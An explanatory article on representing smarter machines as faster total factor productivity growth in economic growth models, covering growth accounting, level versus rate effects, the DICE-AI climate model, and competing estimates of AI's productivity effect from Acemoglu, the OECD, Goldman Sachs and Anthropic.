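# Modelling smarter machines as faster efficiency improvement in economic growth models

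## Growth models and what "efficiency" means in them

An economic growth model is a small set of equations that relates how much an economy produces to the labour, equipment and knowledge it has. Economists use such models to explain why rich countries have kept getting richer, and to project how fast they might do so in future. Since at least 1998, some have also used them to ask what would happen if machines became as intelligent as people. A simple way to model this is to treat greater machine intelligence as faster improvement in efficiency, which is how much output an economy gets from the same workers and machines. The modeller changes the rate of improvement and calculates how income would grow as a result. The modeller can then estimate when an economy might afford technologies that now look impractical, such as fusion power or a space elevator.

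### The production function

At the core of most growth models is a production function, an equation that turns inputs into output. The usual textbook version is

Y = A K^a L^(1−a)

Y is the economy's annual output, adjusted for inflation. K is capital, the stock of machines, buildings, vehicles and software. L is labour, usually counted in hours. The exponent a, which lies between zero and one, sets the weight of capital relative to labour. In competitive markets it equals the share of national income that goes to the owners of capital. *The Facts of Economic Growth* (Charles I. Jones, 2015) reports that this share averaged 34.2% in the United States between 1948 and 2000 and had reached 38.7% by 2012. Economists customarily round it to one third.

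When a is one third, 10% more capital and 10% more labour together give 10% more output, but doubling K while L stays fixed raises output by only about 26%. The next doubling takes twice as many new machines and again raises output by about 26%. An economy therefore cannot keep getting richer just by adding equipment.

A works differently because it multiplies everything else, so if A rises by 10%, the same workers with the same machines produce 10% more. Growth theorists call A "technology" or "efficiency", and statistical agencies call it total factor productivity (TFP), meaning output per unit of labour and capital combined. "Efficiency" here is broader than in engineering, since a hardier strain of rice, a shorter delivery route and a better-run factory all raise A.

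Economists don't take the equation literally. Jones points out that a whole economy obeys a single production function only under very stringent conditions, but that economists use one anyway to interpret the data. Robert Solow, who built the standard model in the 1950s, recalled in his Nobel lecture, *Growth Theory and After* (1987), that he had been "very skeptical about this device".

### How economists measure TFP

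No instrument measures A. Economists infer it from what they can count, using the production function rewritten in growth rates:

growth of Y ≈ growth of A + a × growth of K + (1−a) × growth of L

Economists know the growth of output, capital and labour, and roughly what a is, so they solve for the remaining term. This procedure is called growth accounting, and the remaining term is often called the "Solow residual" after Robert Solow, who, according to a Macmillan textbook, first showed how to compute it.

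For example, the latest official American figures, in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026), show that output in the private nonfarm business sector grew 2.6% in 2025. Capital input grew 2.7% and labour input 1.1%. Weighted by their shares of cost, with capital's share a little under 0.4, the two inputs together grew 1.7%. TFP growth is the remainder, which the agency reports as 0.8% rather than 0.9% because of rounding. TFP growth averaged 0.9% a year from 1987 to 2025, including 1.3% in 2000–07 and 0.6% in 2007–19.

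The residual, TFP, includes all growth that measured inputs don't explain. The Bureau lists technological change, returns to scale and the reallocation of resources among its contents, and Jones recalls an older label for it, "measure of our ignorance". TFP fell for two decades in Italy and Spain. Those countries had clearly not lost technical knowledge, so Jones (2022), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, attributes the decline to misallocation, with labour and capital stuck in the wrong firms. The residual also depends on what counts as an input. The Bureau counts software and research spending as capital, so when firms buy more of either, part of the resulting growth is attributed to K instead of the residual.

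One more piece of arithmetic matters for any projection. When A rises, the economy gets richer, invests more and ends up with more capital, which raises output again. Over long periods American capital has grown about as fast as output. Putting that into the growth equation gives

growth of output per worker = growth of A ÷ (1−a)

With a at one third, each percentage point of TFP growth eventually yields one and a half points of income growth. Some economists report TFP growth in labour-augmenting units, which already include this multiplication. This is partly why American TFP growth since the 1950s is about 1.3% a year in Jones's 2022 review, while the Bureau's figure since 1987 is 0.9%. The periods and sectors also differ. Comparing two projections therefore requires knowing which unit each one uses.

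### Growth rates and doubling times

Output per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year for a century and a half. Dividing 70 by the percentage growth rate gives roughly the number of years output per person takes to double. At 1% a year it doubles in 70 years, at 2% in 35, and at 4% in a little under 18. The rule is less accurate at higher rates. At 30% a year it gives 2.3 years, but the true figure is 2.6.

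Small growth rates compound over such a long period. In Jones's 2015 data, American output per person rose nearly seventeenfold, from about $3,000 in 1870 to more than $50,000 in 2014. Growth varied, from 2.5% a year in 1950–73 to 1.8% in 1973–95, but never stayed far from its average for long. Electricity, cars, antibiotics and computers all spread during this period, and none of them produced a lasting change in the trend. Anyone who claims that AI will produce one has to account for that record.

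The record of steady growth is also short. In Western Europe and the United States combined, income per person grew about 0.15% a year between 1500 and 1820, which would take more than 450 years to double it. Between 1900 and 2006 it grew 1.94% a year, more than ten times as fast. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of the theoretical literature, Trammell and Korinek (2023) treat steady growth as a recent anomaly in this longer history and see no reason to insist that growth cannot accelerate again.

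### Level effects and rate effects

An improvement in efficiency can have a level effect or a rate effect. A level effect is a one-time gain that makes the economy richer without changing its long-run growth rate. For example, in an economy growing at 2% a year, an invention might raise income per person from 100 to 110 overnight, after which growth continues at 2%. A rate effect is a lasting change in how fast efficiency improves, and its consequences compound. In the same economy, growth might instead rise to 3% and stay there.

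| Years from now | 2% growth, no change | One-time 10% gain, then 2% | 3% growth from now on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 110 | 100 |
| 10 | 122 | 134 | 134 |
| 50 | 269 | 296 | 438 |
| 100 | 724 | 797 | 1,922 |

The faster-growing economy needs about ten years to catch up with the one that had the windfall, and after a century it is well over twice as rich.

In Solow's best-known result, a permanent rise in a country's saving rate has a level effect. The country grows faster for a while and ends up richer than it would have been, but its growth then slows to the old rate. Earlier growth theory had seemed to imply that a country with spare labour could double its growth rate by doubling its saving rate. In Solow's model, the permanent growth of output per worker depends only on "the rate of technological progress in the broadest sense".

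Level effects can be large, and they can take decades to play out, during which they look just like faster growth. Jones's 2022 review splits the 2% annual growth of American income per person since about 1950 into its sources. Rising education contributed roughly 0.5 percentage points a year, a larger share of the population in work 0.2, better allocation of talent and resources perhaps 0.3 (a figure Jones says is provisional), and a growing share of people doing research about 0.7. All of these have ceilings. Years of schooling, for example, cannot rise forever, and the American average has already levelled off. Yet together these sources account for more than 80% of the growth of the past half-century, so a forecaster who looked only at the data for those decades could easily have mistaken a series of level effects for a permanent growth rate.

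### A question on a mailing list in 1998

The distinction decided an early exchange about machine intelligence. Robin Hanson (1998), then a health policy scholar at Berkeley, posted *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence* to an internet mailing list on 30 September. He announced a paper that took a standard growth model and added machines able to substitute for human workers. He reported that growth rates could easily rise tenfold or more.

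Four days later Doug Bailey (1998), who claimed to know only a little economics, replied under the same subject line with several questions. Bailey remembered reading that some poor countries would do better to waste less of what they had than to acquire more, and wondered whether AI might reduce waste in a similar way everywhere. Bailey asked what "drastically increased efficiency in capital utilization" would do to growth models.

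Hanson replied on 5 October that standard models already assume the economy gets steadily better at using its capital. He argued that unless Bailey could give a particular reason to expect that rate of improvement to change, the models already included the effect.

Bailey gave examples: software that replaces MBA-trained managers and evaluates more scenarios than they could, financial agents that reassess every division and product line as new data arrive, and factories that continually adjust their plans to the price and availability of materials. Hanson answered that these sounded like cheaper computation, which the model included.

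The production function shows that Hanson's first answer is partly right but leaves something out. Suppose AI allowed every firm to get twice the service from each machine it owns. Replacing K with 2K multiplies output by 2^a, or about 1.26 if a is one third, which is the same effect as a 26% rise in A. The richer economy then invests more, and the gain settles at around 41%, equal to 17 or 18 years of ordinary growth. After that, growth returns to 2% a year, so the gain is enormous but is still a level effect. Most of Bailey's examples are of this type, since they describe resources going to better uses, and there is a limit to how well anyone can allocate a given stock of resources. To change the long-run path, AI would have to keep raising efficiency faster than before. Over a twenty-year planning horizon, though, the jump Bailey had in mind could matter as much as a modest change in the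 growth rate, and a steady trend line does not include it.

### Three kinds of growth model

Bailey had also asked whether a different family of models would suit AI better. The families differ in their assumptions about what improves A. In an exogenous growth model, such as Solow's, the modeller sets the rate of improvement, and nothing in the model economy can change it. In a fully endogenous model, research produces the improvements, and a constant number of researchers can keep efficiency growing at a constant percentage rate indefinitely, so a permanent increase in research permanently raises the growth rate. In a semi-endogenous model, research also produces the improvements, but each further percentage gain takes more effort than the last. Lasting growth therefore requires ever more research, and a one-time increase in the number of researchers speeds up growth only temporarily. Jones,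 who favours the semi-endogenous kind, points out that American research effort has grown considerably since the 1930s while TFP growth has held steady or declined, which is hard to reconcile with the fully endogenous assumption.

Hanson chose an exogenous model partly to make his case more persuasive. Endogenous models produce large swings in growth more easily, and economists agreed less about how to build them, so a sceptic shown a tenfold acceleration from one could accuse Hanson of rigging the result. Another member of the list, J. Maxwell Legg, objected that a lack of consensus was a reason to try more models. Hanson replied on 7 October that he meant the exogenous model as something like a lower bound on growth, not as the closest match to reality. He added that a more realistic model would be more complex, and therefore harder to evaluate and compare with others.

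Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* illustrates how much the choice matters. In its exogenous version, a slight fall in the importance of human labour shortened the economy's doubling time from 16 years to 14. In a variant where technology improves with accumulated production experience, the same fall shortened it to 13 months.

The exogenous choice is therefore conservative about feedback, but less obviously so about everything else. Such a model assumes a fixed rate of improvement whether or not anyone does the research. Jones argues in a 2022 review that growth at the frontier could slow markedly as population growth weakens and the one-time gains from schooling and research run out. Hanson's lower bound holds only if the background improvement continues.

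### The choices a modeller makes

Experts seem to disagree about assumptions of this sort. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) found in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* that disagreement among experts came mainly from different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less from different beliefs about how fast AI would progress.

The modeller first decides where intelligence enters the model. It can raise A across the whole economy, make computing cheaper, as in Hanson's reply to Bailey, automate work in production, or automate research. This choice can change the result completely. Trammell and Korinek find that automating all of production would raise growth dramatically even if humans still did the research, whereas automating research alone might not. The modeller then chooses the size of the change and whether it is a one-time step or a lasting change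 in the growth rate. The last decision is which effects feed back into growth. An exogenous model has very little feedback beyond the extra capital that a richer economy can buy, while an endogenous model may also let the speed of discovery change.

The last element is whatever limits growth, traditionally land and natural resources. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, places more emphasis on weak links, tasks that stay slow and limit total output however cheap the other tasks become. Jones observes that someone with a desktop computer today has 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times more productive, because a person still has to decide what the machine should calculate.

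## Raising the rate of efficiency improvement across the whole economy

The easiest way to represent smarter machines in a growth model is to make A grow faster and leave the rest of the model alone. The modeller needs no theory of how AI produces the improvement, only a number for its size. The procedure has five steps:

1. Fix a baseline, meaning a path for TFP growth, population and saving in a world without the change.
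2. Add an increment to TFP growth, such as one percentage point a year, and decide when it starts and how long it lasts.
3. Let capital adjust. Each year the economy invests part of its output while some of its existing capital wears out, so work out the capital stock afresh for every year.
4. Compound the yearly growth over the whole period.
5. Compare income with the baseline in the same year.

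Official forecasters work in much the same way. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares budget forecasts for the US Congress, projects the economy's capacity with a Solow-type model. Betz (2025), in *CBO's Economic Forecast*, explains that the agency starts from a 25-year weighted average of TFP growth, then adds the effects of policy or economic changes that depart from that period's experience. AI is now one of those changes, and CBO adds 0.1 percentage points to annual TFP growth over the next decade to account for it, according to Third Way's *How Will AI Impact the Federal Budget*. Baseline growth can also vary over time. CBO (2026) projects that potential output, the most the economy can sustainably produce, will grow 2.1% a year from 2026 to 2030 but only 1.8% from 2031 to 2036.

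### A worked example

In an economy with a constant population and a capital share of one third, income per person grows 1.5 times as fast as TFP in the steady state, where capital and output grow at the same rate. Income per person therefore grows 1.5% a year if TFP grows 1% a year, and 3% a year if TFP grows 2%. Over thirty years, income per person is multiplied by about 1.6 in the first case and about 2.4 in the second.

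Now suppose the same economy instead gets a one-time 10% gain in efficiency. Income jumps by 10% immediately and settles about 15% above its old path once capital has caught up, because 1.1^1.5 is about 1.15. Growth then returns to 1.5% a year. Whelan (2014), in *The Solow Model*, notes that a one-off rise in efficiency has the same effect as a one-off rise in the saving rate.

The table shows income per person in both cases, starting from 100. The columns with gradual adjustment assume that the economy invests a constant share of its output and that 5% of its capital wears out each year.

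| Years from now | No change | TFP growth of 2%, using the steady-state rate | TFP growth of 2%, with capital adjusting gradually | One-time 10% gain, with capital adjusting gradually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 110 |
| 10 | 116 | 135 | 129 | 130 |
| 30 | 156 | 244 | 225 | 178 |
| 50 | 211 | 442 | 401 | 242 |

### Why income lags behind the steady-state figures

The 3% rate applies only once capital has caught up with technology, which takes decades. In the first year after the acceleration, TFP grows 2%, but the capital stock is still growing at the old 1.5%. Since capital has a weight of one third, output grows by 2% plus a third of 1.5%, or 2.5%. Some of the extra output is invested, so capital grows a little faster the next year, and so does output. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare explains that this loop runs very slowly because capital accumulates slowly. In the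 example, income growth reaches 2.7% after ten years and 2.9% after thirty.

Compounding the steady-state rate from the start therefore overstates the benefit. After ten years the faster economy is 11% richer than the baseline, whereas the steady-state rate implies 16%. After thirty years the figures are 44% and 56%. A faster-growing economy that saves the same share of its income ends up with less capital per unit of output, which in this example leaves income permanently about 10% below the steady-state projection.

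A CBO scenario also shows a smaller effect than the steady-state rule implies. American Action Forum's *Highlights of CBO's Long-Term Alternative Scenarios Report* says that output in 2054 would be about 14% lower if TFP grew half a percentage point a year more slowly than in the agency's baseline. Under the steady-state rule, income growth would be 0.75 points a year lower, which would reduce income by 20% after thirty years. Gradual adjustment explains some of the difference. Coverage probably explains more of it, since CBO changed productivity only in the nonfarm business sector, not across the whole economy, in an earlier run reported in *The Long-Term Budget Outlook Under Alternative Scenarios*.

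### DICE-AI: faster TFP growth in a climate model

Ye, Tol and Wang (2026), in *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*, use a more elaborate version of the procedure. They start from DICE-2023, a leading model of the world economy and climate by Barrage and Nordhaus. In DICE, production causes emissions, emissions warm the planet, and warming destroys part of output. A hypothetical planner divides each period's output between consumption, investment and emission cuts so as to maximise welfare over time. Ye and colleagues add an AI sector with its own capital and workers, and the planner also chooses how much to invest in it. They call the result DICE-AI. TFP in the rest of the economy then grows according to this equation:

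growth of A = g_base + θ × (y − y_base) × A^(−beta)

- g_base is the baseline rate of TFP growth, which the modellers set from outside.
- y is the output of the AI sector.
- y_base is the AI output already implicit in the DICE-2023 projections. Ye and colleagues calculate it by holding AI investment at its 2020 share of world output, 0.31%. Only AI output above this amount adds to growth.
- θ converts the additional AI output into TFP growth.
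- A^(−beta) represents diminishing returns to research, the assumption behind semi-endogenous models. With beta at 3.1, a doubling of efficiency cuts the effect of a given amount of AI output to less than an eighth.

The baseline is thus exogenous, as in the simple procedure, but the increment depends on how much the planner invests in AI.

AI also affects output through a second channel, automation. As machines take over tasks from workers, the exponent on capital in the production function rises from its starting value of 0.30 towards a ceiling:

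a = a_max − (a_max − 0.30) × e^(−φ × (y − y_base))

Here a_max is the ceiling and φ sets how quickly the capital share approaches it as AI output grows. A larger exponent shifts weight from labour to capital, the input that the economy can accumulate. The size of this effect depends on the units of capital, so anyone who copies this channel should check them. Output per person equals A times capital per person raised to the power a, and DICE-AI starts with about $38,000 of capital per person. If A stays fixed, raising a from 0.30 to 0.35 increases output by 20% with capital in thousands of dollars and by 69% with capital in dollars. The equation alone cannot determine the size of the effect, so the modeller has to tie it to outside evidence.

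Ye and colleagues run the model for two scenarios. In the first, AI resembles earlier information technology. They choose θ so that AI raises TFP by a total of 0.265% over the decade to 2030, half of economist Daron Acemoglu's central estimate, and set the ceiling on the capital share at 0.34. In the second, AI resembles an industrial revolution. Direct evidence for this is scarce, so they choose values that reproduce past accelerations. They lower beta to 2, which they describe as an assumed value, and raise the ceiling on the capital share to 0.40.

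| | No additional AI | AI like earlier information technology | AI like an industrial revolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of output per person in 2100, before climate damage | 1.8% | 2.1% | 4.1% |
| Warming by 2100 with little climate policy | 3.4°C | 3.5°C | 4.2°C |
| Share of AI's benefits lost to climate costs, little climate policy | – | 21% | 27% |
| Share lost with the best carbon tax | – | 4% | 1% |

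In the information-technology scenario, AI makes output per person about 4% higher by mid-century and 14% higher by 2100. Both this scenario and the industrial-revolution scenario add to warming, because a larger economy emits more and because building and powering data centres also causes emissions. With little climate policy, annual emissions in 2100 are 62 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide without additional AI, 76 billion in the information-technology scenario and 111 billion in the industrial-revolution scenario. These figures are net of the emissions that AI helps to avoid.

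The climate costs in the table also assume that AI helps people adapt to a warmer world. Without that help, and with little climate policy, the costs rise to 36% of AI's benefits in the information-technology scenario and 30% in the industrial-revolution one. A carbon tax reduces them to a few per cent, so most of the cost comes from weak policy rather than growth itself.

The losses depend heavily on whether warming reduces the level of output or its growth rate. The standard DICE damage function removes a share of each year's output. Ye and colleagues also try an estimate in which 3°C of warming slows annual growth by about 0.6 percentage points. With that estimate and little climate policy, climate costs equal 106% of AI's benefits in the information-technology scenario, so the world would be better off without the additional AI. In the industrial-revolution scenario, they equal 45%.

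### Mistaking a level gain for a rate

A serious mistake in this kind of modelling is to treat a one-time gain as a permanent increase in the growth rate. *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (Arnon, 2025) estimates that AI's contribution to annual TFP growth in the United States will peak at 0.2 percentage points in 2032, then fade as fewer firms are left to adopt it. A lasting boost of just under 0.04 points remains because the sectors that use AI most also have the fastest TFP growth. The paper projects that TFP in 2075 will be 3.7% higher than it would have been without AI. Applying the peak 0.2 points every year from 2025 would instead give a gain of 10.5% by 2075, nearly three times as much.

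Arnon calculates the gain using a method of Acemoglu's that limits its size. The long-run rise in TFP equals the share of the economy's tasks that AI affects multiplied by the percentage cost saving on those tasks, and neither number can exceed 100%. Once firms have adopted AI wherever it is profitable, the saving stops adding to growth. Federal Reserve economists, in a report covered by Fortune (2025), similarly expect AI's contribution to productivity growth to depend on how quickly the economy reaches the new level. A 3.7% gain adds about 0.36 percentage points to annual growth if it is spread over ten years, but only 0.07 if it is spread over fifty.

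The correct way to model such a gain is therefore to raise the growth rate until a set end date. Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook* (2026) describes a scenario in which a Yale team assumed that productivity would grow 2.5% a year for five years, compared with 1.8% over the past decade. After five years, productivity would be about 3.5% higher than if it had grown at 1.8%. If a modeller left out the end date and ran the scenario for thirty years, the gain would be 23%.

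In DICE-AI, Ye and colleagues use Acemoglu's estimate, a total for ten years, to set θ, which governs growth until 2100. Their arithmetic is sound, because in their equation AI keeps producing new improvements for as long as AI output stays above the baseline. The planner also raises AI investment from 0.31% of world output to more than 3% by the end of the century, which sustains the effect. But an estimate of AI's effect on costs over ten years is weak evidence about its effect on innovation over eighty. Much of the 14% gain by 2100 comes from the form of the equation.

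### Counting automation twice

Zeytoon-Nejad (2026), in *AI and the Economy*, uses a graph of output against capital to distinguish two ways AI can raise output. When firms buy AI systems, the economy has more capital and moves along its existing curve. When AI helps firms make better use of the labour and capital they already have, TFP rises and the whole curve shifts upwards.

Suppose an insurer buys software that processes claims, and its output rises by 5%. Part of that 5% is the ordinary return on the software, which growth accounting already assigns to capital. A modeller who adds the software to K and also raises A by the full 5% counts that return twice. Raising the capital share a to represent the automated tasks could count part of it a third time. To avoid this, Ye and colleagues hold the capital share fixed when they calibrate TFP growth, and hold TFP growth at its baseline when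 they calibrate the capital share. The risk of double counting is also one reason they give for using only half of Acemoglu's estimate.

Confusing two measures of productivity can cause the same problem. "Productivity" in news reports often means output per hour of work, which already includes the contribution of capital. If a modeller enters a forecast of output per hour as TFP growth and then lets capital adjust, the model adds capital's contribution again. With a capital share of one third, the projected acceleration is 1.5 times as large as it should be.

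The baseline may already include AI. CBO (2026) lists wider adoption of generative AI among the influences on its growth projections, so anyone adding an AI scenario to them should first remove the 0.1 points that CBO has included for AI. DICE-2023 draws on forecasts by experts who included specialists in the economics of AI, so Ye and colleagues adjust baseline TFP growth to avoid counting AI twice.

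### Choosing a historical analogy

The 4.1% growth in the industrial-revolution scenario follows almost directly from an assumption. Ye and colleagues collected three historical accelerations. Productivity growth in England rose from about 2% to 5% per decade during the First Industrial Revolution, a factor of 2.5. World output per person grew 0.54% a year before the Second Industrial Revolution and 1.20% after it, a factor of 2.24. For the digital revolution after 1970, they calculate a rise from 1.20% to 2.50%, a factor of 2.08. They then chose parameters that would multiply growth in 2100 by about 2.3, close to the three factors' average of 2.27. Multiplying the baseline of 1.8% by that average gives 4.1%.

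The results depend heavily on using ratios, because a ratio turns a small change from a very low starting rate into a large one. England's acceleration from 2% to 5% per decade, for example, was only about 0.3 percentage points a year. If each revolution added a fixed number of points to growth instead of multiplying it, the same history would put growth in 2100 at 2.1%, 2.5% or 3.1%, depending on the revolution. The lowest of these matches the result of the information-technology scenario. The historical record doesn't show whether the next acceleration should multiply the existing rate or add to it.

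The multiplier also depends on which countries the data cover. World averages rise when poorer countries catch up by adopting technologies that already exist elsewhere. The United States was at or near the technological frontier for most of the period, and its long-run growth rate barely changed. A modeller who drew the analogy from American data would get a multiplier close to one for both electrification and computers, and so would predict almost no acceleration from AI.

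## Choosing how large an acceleration to assume

Historical analogies leave the size of the acceleration largely to the modeller's judgement. Modellers can instead start from experiments that measure how much time AI saves on particular tasks, then add up the savings across the economy. Estimates made this way range from less than 0.1 to more than 1 percentage point of extra TFP growth a year.

### Hulten's theorem

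The rule for adding up the savings, which Arnon's projection also relies on, is Hulten's theorem, after the economist Charles Hulten:

gain in TFP = affected tasks' share of the economy × average cost saving on those tasks

If payroll work makes up 2% of GDP and new software cuts its cost by a quarter, TFP for the whole economy rises by 0.5%.

When payroll work becomes cheaper, clerks also change jobs and firms buy more of the service. The theorem leaves out these effects, which is reasonable if markets are competitive and the improvement is small. Firms were already using their workers and machines as profitably as they could, so a slight rearrangement gains them almost nothing extra. The approximation becomes less reliable for large improvements.

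### Acemoglu's calculation

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, uses the theorem to estimate how much AI will raise American TFP over ten years. The calculation has four inputs.

1. **Exposed tasks: 20%.** Eloundou and colleagues had GPT-4 rate about 19,000 work tasks by how much of each one AI could do. Acemoglu counts a task as exposed if the answer is more than half, and weights occupations by their total wages.
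2. **Share of those tasks that AI can do profitably within ten years: 23%.** This comes from a study of computer vision, software that interprets images. Acemoglu had no equivalent figure for other kinds of AI and admits that extending it to them is "not an innocuous step".
3. **Saving in labour costs: 27%.** This is the average of two experiments. ChatGPT made professionals 40% faster at short writing tasks, and an AI assistant made customer-service agents 14% faster.
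4. **Labour's share of costs: 53.5%.** Saving a worker's time does not make the building or the machines cheaper, so the overall cost saving is 27% of 53.5%, or 14.4%.

The first two inputs give 4.6% of GDP. Multiplying that by 14.4% gives a TFP gain of 0.66% over ten years, or about 0.07 percentage points a year. Some comparisons still use an older figure of 0.71%, which comes from a 2024 draft. Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) quotes that draft's abstract.

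The next table changes one assumption at a time. Acemoglu calculated the first four results, and the last three come from applying the same formula to other values.

| Assumption changed | TFP gain over ten years |
|---|---|
| None | 0.66% |
| AI saves only 7% of labour costs on hard tasks | 0.53% |
| Labour saving of 36%, adding an experiment with programmers | 0.89% |
| 30% of exposed tasks profitable | about 0.9% |
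| 40% of tasks exposed | 1.3% |
| Labour saving of 80% | 2.0% |
| All exposed tasks profitable | 2.9% |

Hard tasks are those with no clear measure of success, such as diagnosing a patient or hiring someone. Acemoglu classifies about 27% of exposed tasks as hard and assumes that AI saves 7% on them, half as much as it did in customer service. The 7% is a guess, because AI had barely been used for such tasks. This assumption gives a total factor productivity gain of 0.53% over ten years, which Acemoglu considers more reasonable than the 0.66% he gets without treating hard tasks separately.

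The inputs are multiplied together, so doubling any one of them doubles the result, but some could plausibly change more than others. Labour's share of costs could not even double, while the 23% figure, which has the weakest evidence behind it, could more than quadruple. Even so, no single change in the table brings the gain close to one percentage point a year.

Acemoglu also converts the 0.66% TFP gain into a GDP gain of 1.16% by assuming that capital grows in proportion. If investment instead responds as it did to earlier automation, the GDP gain is about 1.4–1.56%. A modeller whose growth model already lets capital adjust should enter the TFP gain.

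### The higher estimates

Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025) at the OECD apply a version of the same method sector by sector in *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*. They estimate that AI will add 0.4–1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth in the United States and Britain over ten years, and 0.2–0.8 points in Italy and Japan, which have fewer jobs in fields such as finance and software.

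They assume that AI raises productivity by 30% on the tasks it affects. In knowledge-intensive services, 50–80% of tasks are exposed to AI, compared with roughly 10–30% in farming, mining and construction. By 2034, about 30% of American firms would use AI intensively if it spread as slowly as electricity did, and about 60% if it spread as fast as mobile phones. The exposure ratings reflect what language models could do in 2023, but the faster scenarios also include software built on those models.

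Much of the difference from Acemoglu comes from how the 30% saving is counted. Filippucci and colleagues treat all of it as a TFP gain, reasoning that a worker who finishes sooner also frees up the desk and the computer. Acemoglu counts only the labour saving, which leaves 14.4%. The OECD economists' estimates for TFP are lower than those for labour productivity. *Miracle or Myth?* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2024) puts the TFP gain at 0.25–0.6 points a year, and a review, *Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Productivity* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2025), gives 0.3–0.7 for the United States.

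In 2023, the investment bank Goldman Sachs estimated that AI could raise annual American labour productivity growth by 1.5 percentage points during ten years of widespread adoption. The bank's economists expect workers to spend some of the time they save on new tasks, which Acemoglu leaves out of his 0.66% figure. The ten years are not tied to particular dates, and Goldman Sachs expects AI to be adding only 0.4 percentage points to American GDP growth by 2034.

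Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, estimated time savings from records of actual use instead of experiments. In November 2025 it had Claude read 100,000 user conversations and estimate how long each task took and how long a professional would have needed without AI. By these estimates, the tasks would have taken about 90 minutes on average without AI, and the time saving was 80%. If everyone adopted late-2025 models within ten years, labour productivity growth would rise by 1.8 percentage points a year and TFP growth by 1.1.

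Claude's time estimates are informative but imprecise. On 1,000 software tasks with recorded completion times, they had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the true times, compared with 0.50 for the developers' own estimates. Claude's estimates also tended to be too high. The conversations also leave out the time people spend afterwards checking and correcting the work, which is a more serious problem. Controlled trials have mostly found savings between 14% and 56%, and some have found that AI slowed people down.

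In January 2026 Anthropic repeated the exercise with a million conversations and again got 1.8 points. Adjusting for tasks at which Claude failed lowered the estimate to 1.0–1.2, and assuming that the slower tasks in each job act as weak links lowered it further, to 0.6–0.8.

The result also depends on Anthropic's decision to count only tasks that appeared at least 200 times in the million conversations. Counting every task that appeared at least 15 times would have raised the estimate from 1.8 points to about 5. Anthropic chose the threshold of 200 because it reproduced the earlier result, so the agreement between the two studies is not independent confirmation.

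The table below puts the estimates in a common unit. Where a source gives only labour productivity, the TFP column shows two thirds of that figure, which assumes a capital share of one third.

| Estimate for the United States | Labour productivity, points a year | TFP, points a year | Period | Generation of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.12 | 0.07 | Ten years | Experiments with early generative AI; exposure includes expected software |
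| Filippucci and colleagues | 0.4–1.3 | 0.3–0.9 | Ten years, to 2034 | Language models of 2023, with added software in the faster scenarios |
| Goldman Sachs | 1.5 | 1.0 | Ten years of widespread adoption | Generative AI as seen in 2023 |
| Anthropic, November 2025 | 1.8 | 1.1 | Ten years to universal adoption | Claude models of 2025 |
| Anthropic, January 2026, with failures and weak links | 0.6–0.8 | 0.4–0.5 | Ten years | Claude models of 2025 |

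### Why the estimates differ more than tenfold

Anthropic's TFP figure is about 16 times Acemoglu's, although both use Hulten's theorem. *The AI Productivity Gap* (Adhikari 2026) attributes the difference to estimates of how much AI speeds up work. It reports that AI reaches 18–20% of total wages in both sources, but that people work 1.2–1.6 times as fast with AI in laboratory experiments and 9–12 times as fast in the usage data.

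Speed explains much of the gap, but adoption matters too. Replacing Acemoglu's assumptions one after another shows how much each contributes:

- Counting all exposed tasks, instead of the 23% that are profitable, raises the ten-year gain from 0.66% to 2.9%.
- Raising the labour saving from 27% to 80% then takes it to 8.6%.
- Measuring that saving in logarithms, as Anthropic does, takes it to about 17%.

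Anthropic's own total is lower, at about 11%, mainly because it assumes no gain on tasks missing from its data.

A worker who saves 80% of the time on a task does it five times as fast, and the natural logarithm of 5 is 1.6, twice 0.8. The logarithm and the fraction of time saved are nearly equal for small savings, so the choice between them hardly affects Acemoglu's result. For large savings, the right measure depends on what people do when the task becomes cheaper. If they want no more of it than before, the economy gains only the 80% saving. If they keep spending the same amount on it and get five times as much, the logarithm is correct. Nobody yet knows which case is closer to the truth for most office work.

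### How long the increment should last

All these estimates describe a gain that arrives over about ten years, so the increment should normally end then. A longer period may be justified. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026) distinguish ordinary innovations, whose effect on growth fades once most firms have adopted them, from two kinds with longer-lasting effects. General-purpose technologies keep improving and lead to further inventions. Inventions in the method of invention make research more efficient. A modeller who thinks AI belongs to either group needs to model how it keeps producing improvements, because savings on existing tasks cannot show how long the improvements will continue.

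### What the statistics show so far

American productivity has grown quickly of late. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), output per hour in the nonfarm business sector rose at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020, and was 2.4% higher than a year earlier. Since the end of 2019 it has grown 2.3% a year, compared with 1.5% between 2007 and 2019.

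An acceleration of 0.8 points is within the OECD range, but AI does not explain its timing well. Nearly half of the period since 2019 came before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The 2.3% is also close to the 2.2% average since 1947, so the slow years after 2007 may be the exception. TFP, the quantity that matters here, grew 0.8% in 2025, slightly below its average since 1987.

Investment also complicates the choice, because more capital per worker raises output per hour even if efficiency (A) does not change. Fortune (2026) reported in March that analysts expected the largest cloud and AI infrastructure companies to spend $667 billion on capital projects during the year.

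Quarterly figures are also noisy. Times of Oman's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports a first estimate of 3.6% for US labour productivity growth in the third quarter. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* gave a first estimate for the year to that quarter that was 0.3 percentage points below the revised one. That revision is more than twice the yearly effect on output that Acemoglu predicts.

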